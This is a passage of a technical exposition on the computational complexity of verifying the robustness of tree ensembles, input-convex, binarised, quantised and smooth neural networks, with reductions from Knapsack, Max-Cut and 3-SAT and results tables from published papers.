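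A hundred stumps, each testing a different input, have 2¹⁰⁰ boxes, but the method checks only 200 leaf values. A query can therefore be easy even when the number of boxes is huge. Adding a second level of comparisons is enough to make it hard, because each of the Max-Cut trees tests only two inputs.

For deeper trees, Andriushchenko and Hein use the leaf-sum bound and train the trees to improve it. On MNIST, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 12.5 per cent when every pixel may change by up to 0.3.

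### A budget shared between inputs

The method for stumps relies on the ℓ∞ norm, which lets every input change by the full radius. Other norms, such as ℓ1, limit the combined change across inputs. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed inputs. For any finite p above 0, the ℓp norm adds the p-th powers of the absolute changes and takes the p-th root, so ℓ2 is Euclidean distance.

Take three stumps and a model that accepts an input when their sum is above 8:

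- The first returns 4 if x₁ ≤ 3, and 0 otherwise.
- The second returns 5 if x₂ ≤ 4, and 0 otherwise.
- The third returns 7 if x₃ ≤ 5, and 0 otherwise.

At (0, 0, 0) the sum is 16, so an attacker has to lower it by at least 8. This requires changing the output of at least two stumps, and any two are enough.

| Norm | Cheapest change | r\* |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | raise x₁ past 3 and x₂ past 4 | 4 |
| ℓ0 | change any two inputs | 2 |
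| ℓ1 | raise x₁ past 3 and x₂ past 4 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| ℓ2 | raise x₁ past 3 and x₂ past 4 | √(9 + 16) = 5 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that verifying the ℓp robustness of an ensemble of decision stumps is NP-complete for every finite p above 0. The ℓ0 case can be solved by finding the largest fall in the ensemble's output that each input can cause by itself, sorting these falls and taking the largest ones.

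The proof starts from Knapsack, the problem of choosing items with a total weight of at most C and a total value of at least D. Each item becomes a stump on its own input. For ℓ1, the threshold lies as far from the starting point as the item is heavy, and crossing it lowers the score by the item's value. An attacker with budget C then faces exactly the Knapsack problem. For other values of p, the distance is the p-th root of the weight. (The published proof places the changed inputs exactly on their thresholds, where the stumps have not switched yet, and the roots can be irrational. Raising the budget to C + ½ leaves room for both, because the weights are whole numbers.)

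Starting with the input that lowers the score most per unit of change does not always minimise the total change. In the example, input 3 lowers the score by 1.4 per unit, more than either of the others, but starting with it leads to a total change of 8, one more than necessary.

Stumps are still much easier than general ensembles, because knapsack is hard only when its numbers have many digits, while Max-Cut is hard even with leaf values of 0 and 1. If the distances are modest whole numbers, a dynamic programme solves the stump problem by going through the inputs one at a time and storing the lowest score reachable for each amount of budget spent. For other distances, Wang and colleagues round to a grid in the cautious direction, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on r\*. If the grid divides the budget into 100d steps, rounding d distances changes an ℓ1 total by at most 1 per cent of the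 budget. For general ensembles, approximating r\* within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

### Trees whose thresholds stay apart

Verification can also be fast for deeper trees if they do not interfere with one another. Two trees interfere if, for example, one compares x₁ with 10 and the other compares it with 12, when x₁ is 11 and may change by up to 2. Lowering x₁ below 10 changes the result of the first comparison and raising it above 12 changes the second, but no single value of x₁ changes both.

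Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, rule out such conflicts. They call an ensemble large-spread for a radius ε if any two thresholds for the same input in different trees are more than 2ε apart. An input that can move by ε in either direction has a range of length 2ε, so it can cross thresholds in only one tree. Changing the leaf reached in one tree therefore involves different inputs from changing the leaf reached in another, and an attacker can combine these changes without conflict. For the ℓ∞ norm, this makes the leaf-sum bound exact, and one pass through the trees is enough to answer the query.

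For other norms, the answer depends on how the ensemble combines its trees. The 2023 paper covers majority voting, where each tree has one vote. A traversal of each tree finds the smallest change that makes it vote for the wrong class. An attacker must change the votes of just over half of the trees, so the best attack targets those that need the smallest changes. For K trees with N nodes in total, this takes O(N + K log K) time for any ℓp norm.

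If the trees add up scores instead, each possible change adds to the size of the perturbation and shifts the total score, so verification is again a Knapsack problem. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) proves that verification is then NP-hard for ℓ1. The stumps of Wang and colleagues give the same result for every finite p above 0, because stumps that each test a different input are large-spread for every radius.

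The 2024 paper also states that the ℓ0 case is NP-hard, but its proof fails because it replaces each whole number s with a tree that has s inputs, and s can be exponentially larger than its number of digits. The paper's own dynamic programme solves the ℓ0 case in polynomial time, because the ℓ0 budget is a number of inputs and so never exceeds d.

Both papers report how much the restriction reduces accuracy. The table gives results for the ℓ∞ norm, with 101 trees in each voting ensemble. "Robust" is the share of test examples that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. It is given as a range where the verifier ran out of time on some examples.

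| Data | Trees | Radius | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: large-spread | Robust: ordinary | Robust: large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | vote | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Two kinds of clothing | vote | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Malware | vote | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Spam | vote | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | add | 0.03 | 99% | 99% | 75–95% | 97% |
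| Two kinds of clothing | add | 0.015 | 97% | 97% | 47–89% | 88% |
| Spam | add | 0.0008 | 99% | 99% | 61–97% | 96% |

In most of the voting experiments, accuracy fell by no more than three percentage points, but on the malware data it fell by up to ten. The boosted ensembles lost no accuracy under ℓ∞, perhaps because boosting trains each new tree to correct the earlier ones. Under ℓ0 and ℓ1 they lost up to three points. The ℓ0 condition is especially strict because a changed input can take any value, so no two trees may share an input.

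Verification became much faster on most datasets. For 500 clothing images at a radius of 0.015, the specialised verifier took 4 seconds on the large-spread boosted model. SILVA, a general verifier for trees, took 3,448 seconds on an ordinary ensemble of the same size. The digits were an exception. At the smallest radius, SILVA took 1 second and the specialised verifier took 13 seconds.

The 2023 paper proves that extracting such a model from an ordinary trained forest, by choosing the largest large-spread subset of its trees, is NP-hard. The proof is a reduction from the NP-hard problem of finding the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edge between any two of them. The reduction creates a tree for every node and an input for every edge, and the trees at both ends of an edge compare that edge's input with the same threshold. A subset of the trees is then large-spread exactly when no edge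 joins two of the corresponding nodes.

Selecting trees was not enough in the forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, because any two trees already violated the condition. Their algorithm therefore adds the tree with the fewest conflicts and randomly moves the conflicting thresholds apart. For boosted trees, the 2024 method is simpler because it prevents each new tree from using a threshold too close to one in an earlier tree.

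The large-spread condition helps only within the radius chosen before training. Maximising a large-spread ensemble over the whole input space is still NP-hard. This follows from the Max-Cut ensemble with slightly separated thresholds in the discussion of noise. That ensemble is large-spread for a small enough radius, and its extra trees keep its maximum equal to the largest cut.

### Input-convex networks

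Researchers use the term input-convex for the networks whose Lipschitz constant is easier to compute, those with only non-negative weights after the first layer. An LP can minimise the convex output of such a network over any polyhedron S. The LP has these constraints for each hidden unit with weighted sum z and output h:

h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z.

These constraints allow h to exceed max(0, z), but this never lowers the output, because with non-negative weights, an overestimate in one layer can only raise the values in the next or leave them unchanged. The true values of h also satisfy the constraints, so the LP and the network have the same minimum output. The LP doesn't need the upper side of the triangle relaxation, which causes the error in general networks.

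Maximising the output of an input-convex network is still NP-hard, since the Max-Cut network is input-convex because its output is a sum of hidden units, all with weight 1. An LP can determine whether some input has f(x) < t, but it is NP-hard to determine whether some input has f(x) > t.

The same holds for perturbations. If the model accepts when f(x) > 0, the rejected inputs form a convex set. For an accepted input, r\* is the distance to this set, which an LP can find in the ℓ∞ or ℓ1 norm. For a rejected input, r\* is the distance to the outside of the set, which is NP-hard to compute in the ℓ∞ norm. For example, if f(x) = max(x₁, x₂), the model rejects on the quadrant where both inputs are at most 0, which is convex, and accepts on the L-shaped region around it, which is not.

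For rejected inputs, the ℓ1 norm is easier than ℓ∞, the reverse of what happens with stumps. A convex function reaches its maximum over a ball at a corner, and an ℓ1 ball has only 2d corners, against 2ᵈ for ℓ∞. Running the network 2d times therefore gives the largest output within an ℓ1 budget, as long as S imposes no other limits. So neither norm is easier in itself:

| Task | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|
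| Stumps | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Large-spread trees that vote | polynomial | polynomial |
| Large-spread trees that add scores | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Input-convex network, lowest output | polynomial | polynomial |
| Input-convex network, highest output | NP-hard | polynomial |

A network can compute a convex function even if some of its later weights are negative. Froese and colleagues describe a polynomial-time test for convexity in networks with one hidden layer. It groups the units that share a boundary and checks that no group's sum bends downwards. In Bollig's network, the two terms with the boundary x₂ = 0 add up to x₂, which is linear, and the remaining unit bends upwards, so the whole function is convex. With two or more hidden layers, no polynomial-time test exists unless P equals NP.

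Convexity also stops helping when a classifier compares two scores, because the difference between two convex scores need not be convex. Every network with one hidden layer is a difference of two input-convex networks, one containing the units with positive output weights and the other the rest. Queries about such differences are therefore as hard as queries about general networks with one hidden layer.

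If the first layer's weights are also non-negative, raising an input never lowers the output, so both maximising and minimising over a box are easy. The maximum is at the corner where every input is as large as possible, and the minimum is at the opposite corner. The same holds for ensembles in which no tree's output falls when an input rises, a condition that common boosting libraries can impose during training. Optimising under a shared budget remains hard, however, because the stumps in the Knapsack reduction all change in the same direction.

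### Constant values on polyhedra, linear values on boxes

The two standard models pair boxes with constants and polyhedra with linear functions. Two hybrids reverse the pairing:

| Shape of the pieces | Constant values | Linear values |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | tree ensemble | ensemble with linear leaves |
| Polyhedra | binarised network | ReLU network |

A binarised network has only the weights −1 and 1, and each unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and −1 otherwise. These networks are piecewise constant, but verifying them is still NP-hard, by a reduction from 3-SAT. An input of 1 means "true" and −1 means "false". A unit for each clause adds up the clause's three literals and outputs 1 unless the sum is −3. The output unit adds up the clause units and returns 1 only if all of them are 1. The network can therefore output 1 exactly when the formula has a solution.

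Strictly, a binarised network cannot have weights of 0, so every unit receives every value from the layer before. In *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes* (2023), de Colnet and Marquis duplicate units so that an unwanted unit and its copy can be given opposite weights and cancel out. The network's inputs cannot be duplicated, so the construction needs an additional layer after them.

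Depth affects binarised networks much less than ReLU networks. If the inputs are real numbers, the first layer's hyperplanes divide the input space, and later layers can't create new boundaries because their only information is which side of each hyperplane the input is on. With one input and w units in the first layer, there are at most w boundary points, which separate at most w + 1 intervals, however deep the network is. Running the network once at each boundary point and once inside each interval answers any query. The same query is NP-hard for a ReLU network with one input and unlimited depth, because a ReLU passes on a magnitude rather than a single bit, and later layers can extract its digits one after another.

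In an ensemble with linear leaves, each leaf holds a linear function of the inputs instead of a number. LightGBM, a widely used library for boosted trees, can train such models. A leaf tuple still defines a box, and the output on that box is the sum of K linear functions. If S is also a box, the best point can be found without an LP by adding up the coefficients for each input and setting the input to the upper end of its interval if the total is positive and to the lower end if it is negative. Slanted faces therefore make a polyhedral piece slow to check, and the linear function on the piece adds very little work.

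Linear leaves can nevertheless turn an easy problem into a hard one. Ordinary stumps are easy to maximise over a box, but stumps with linear leaves are NP-hard, as another version of Max-Cut shows:

- For each edge {i, j} with i < j, a stump compares xᵢ with ½. It returns xⱼ if xᵢ ≤ ½, and 1 − xⱼ otherwise.
- For each node i with nᵢ edges, a stump returns nᵢ·|xᵢ − ½|, which is linear on each side of ½.

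When all inputs are 0 or 1, the edge stumps count the crossing edges. Rounding a fractional input to the nearer of 0 and 1 changes no comparison. It lowers each of the at most nᵢ edge stumps that use the input by at most the distance moved, and raises the node's own stump by nᵢ times that distance, so the total never falls. The maximum over the unit box is therefore M plus the number of edges, or 2 + 3 = 5 for the triangle.

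These stumps are hard to optimise because each edge stump involves two inputs, one in its comparison and another in its leaves. If every leaf used only the input that its stump tests, the score would again be a sum of functions of one input each, which could be maximised separately. The same distinction applies to ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which are easy to optimise on a box if each unit receives one input, but NP-hard if each unit receives two, as in the Max-Cut network. For models that only add up their parts, the difficulty depends mainly on whether a part involves more than one input, and little on whether it is constant or linear on its pieces.

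### Quantised and smooth networks

A quantised network stores its values in a fixed number of bits, often eight, and rounds after each operation. In 2021 Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić proved that verifying such networks exactly as a computer runs them is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

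The result depends on two assumptions. First, the query may specify the number of digits in binary, so a short query can refer to numbers with exponentially many digits. Second, the condition to be checked may combine numbers digit by digit, for example with a logical "and", instead of only comparing sums. An exponentially long number can record the contents of one memory cell at every step of a long computation, with one digit per step. Doubling the number shifts its digits by one place, so a digit-by-digit condition can compare each step with the next.

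With eight digits, or any number of digits polynomial in the size of the query, a violating input is short and can be checked by running the network on it. The query is therefore in NP, as it is for exact arithmetic, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary eight-digit networks are in a harder class than ReLU networks over the real numbers.

Smooth units are a more serious change because they may make verification undecidable. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) studies networks with functions such as the sigmoid, eˣ/(eˣ + 1). It proves that an algorithm for all verification queries on these networks exists if and only if one exists for deciding statements about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether the latter exists, and the question was still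 open when the paper was written. A ReLU network avoids this problem because it has finitely many linear pieces, and an LP can settle each one.

### Translating one model into another

If we could convert a network into an ensemble of similar size, methods for ensembles would work on networks too. De Colnet and Marquis examine when such conversions exist for classifiers with inputs of 0 or 1, requiring the new model to make the same decision on every input. Their networks use threshold units, which output one of two values, instead of ReLUs.

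A polynomial-time algorithm converts any boosted tree ensemble into a binarised network. It first writes each tree as a circuit of "and" and "or" units and adds up the results using the trees' weights. This produces a network of threshold units with general weights, which another polynomial-time algorithm turns into a binarised network, though it can make the network deeper.

Converting a network to a tree ensemble can require exponential growth in size. One example is parity, which is whether an odd number of the n inputs are 1. Two layers of threshold units can compute it with a number of units proportional to n. But by a theorem of Mikael Goldmann, every boosted ensemble for parity needs at least ¼·(4/3)^(n/2) leaves once n is large enough. Trees are badly suited to parity because any leaf whose path skips even one input is reached by equally many odd and even input vectors, so its value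 pushes the score in the wrong direction as often as in the right one.

Tree models also differ in how compactly they can represent a function. The majority function, which is true when at least half of its n inputs are 1, needs only n stumps but an exponentially large single tree. A boosted ensemble can multiply one tree by 2, another by 4, and so on up to 2ⁿ, while in the forests that de Colnet and Marquis consider, every tree has one vote. Such a forest needs eight copies of a tree to give it the weight 8. For one function with weights of this kind, a boosted ensemble has size O(n²), but every forest has size at least proportional to 2^(n/2)/n^(5/2). If all weights have a fixed number of digits, converting a boosted ensemble to a forest increases its size by only a constant factor, though that factor could be in the billions.

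If one type of model can be translated into another in polynomial time, verifying the second is at least as hard as verifying the first, up to polynomial factors. A polynomial-time algorithm can turn any 3-SAT formula into a random forest, the forest into a boosted ensemble, and the ensemble into a binarised network, so verification is NP-hard for all three. A fast verifier for binarised networks would also give one for boosted trees. But a model can be easy to verify even if it needs exponential space in another form. For example, the n stumps for majority are easy to check on a box, although the equivalent single tree is exponentially large.

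ReLU networks fit into this picture as long as the inputs are 0 or 1. If z is a whole number, then

max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z)

is 1 for z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, so two ReLUs can replace a threshold unit with whole-number weights. Every ensemble therefore has a ReLU network of polynomial size that gives the same decisions on these inputs, and parity again rules out the reverse. A single hidden layer with n ReLUs computes parity by zigzagging between 0 and 1 as the sum of the inputs grows. For three inputs with sum s, the function is max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2), which takes the values 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

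For real-valued inputs, neither model can reproduce the other's scores exactly, because a ReLU network's output is continuous and a tree ensemble's is piecewise constant. A network can approximate each of the ensemble's jumps with a steep ramp and match the ensemble everywhere else. But a verifier would also search the ramps, where the network can output values that the ensemble never does.
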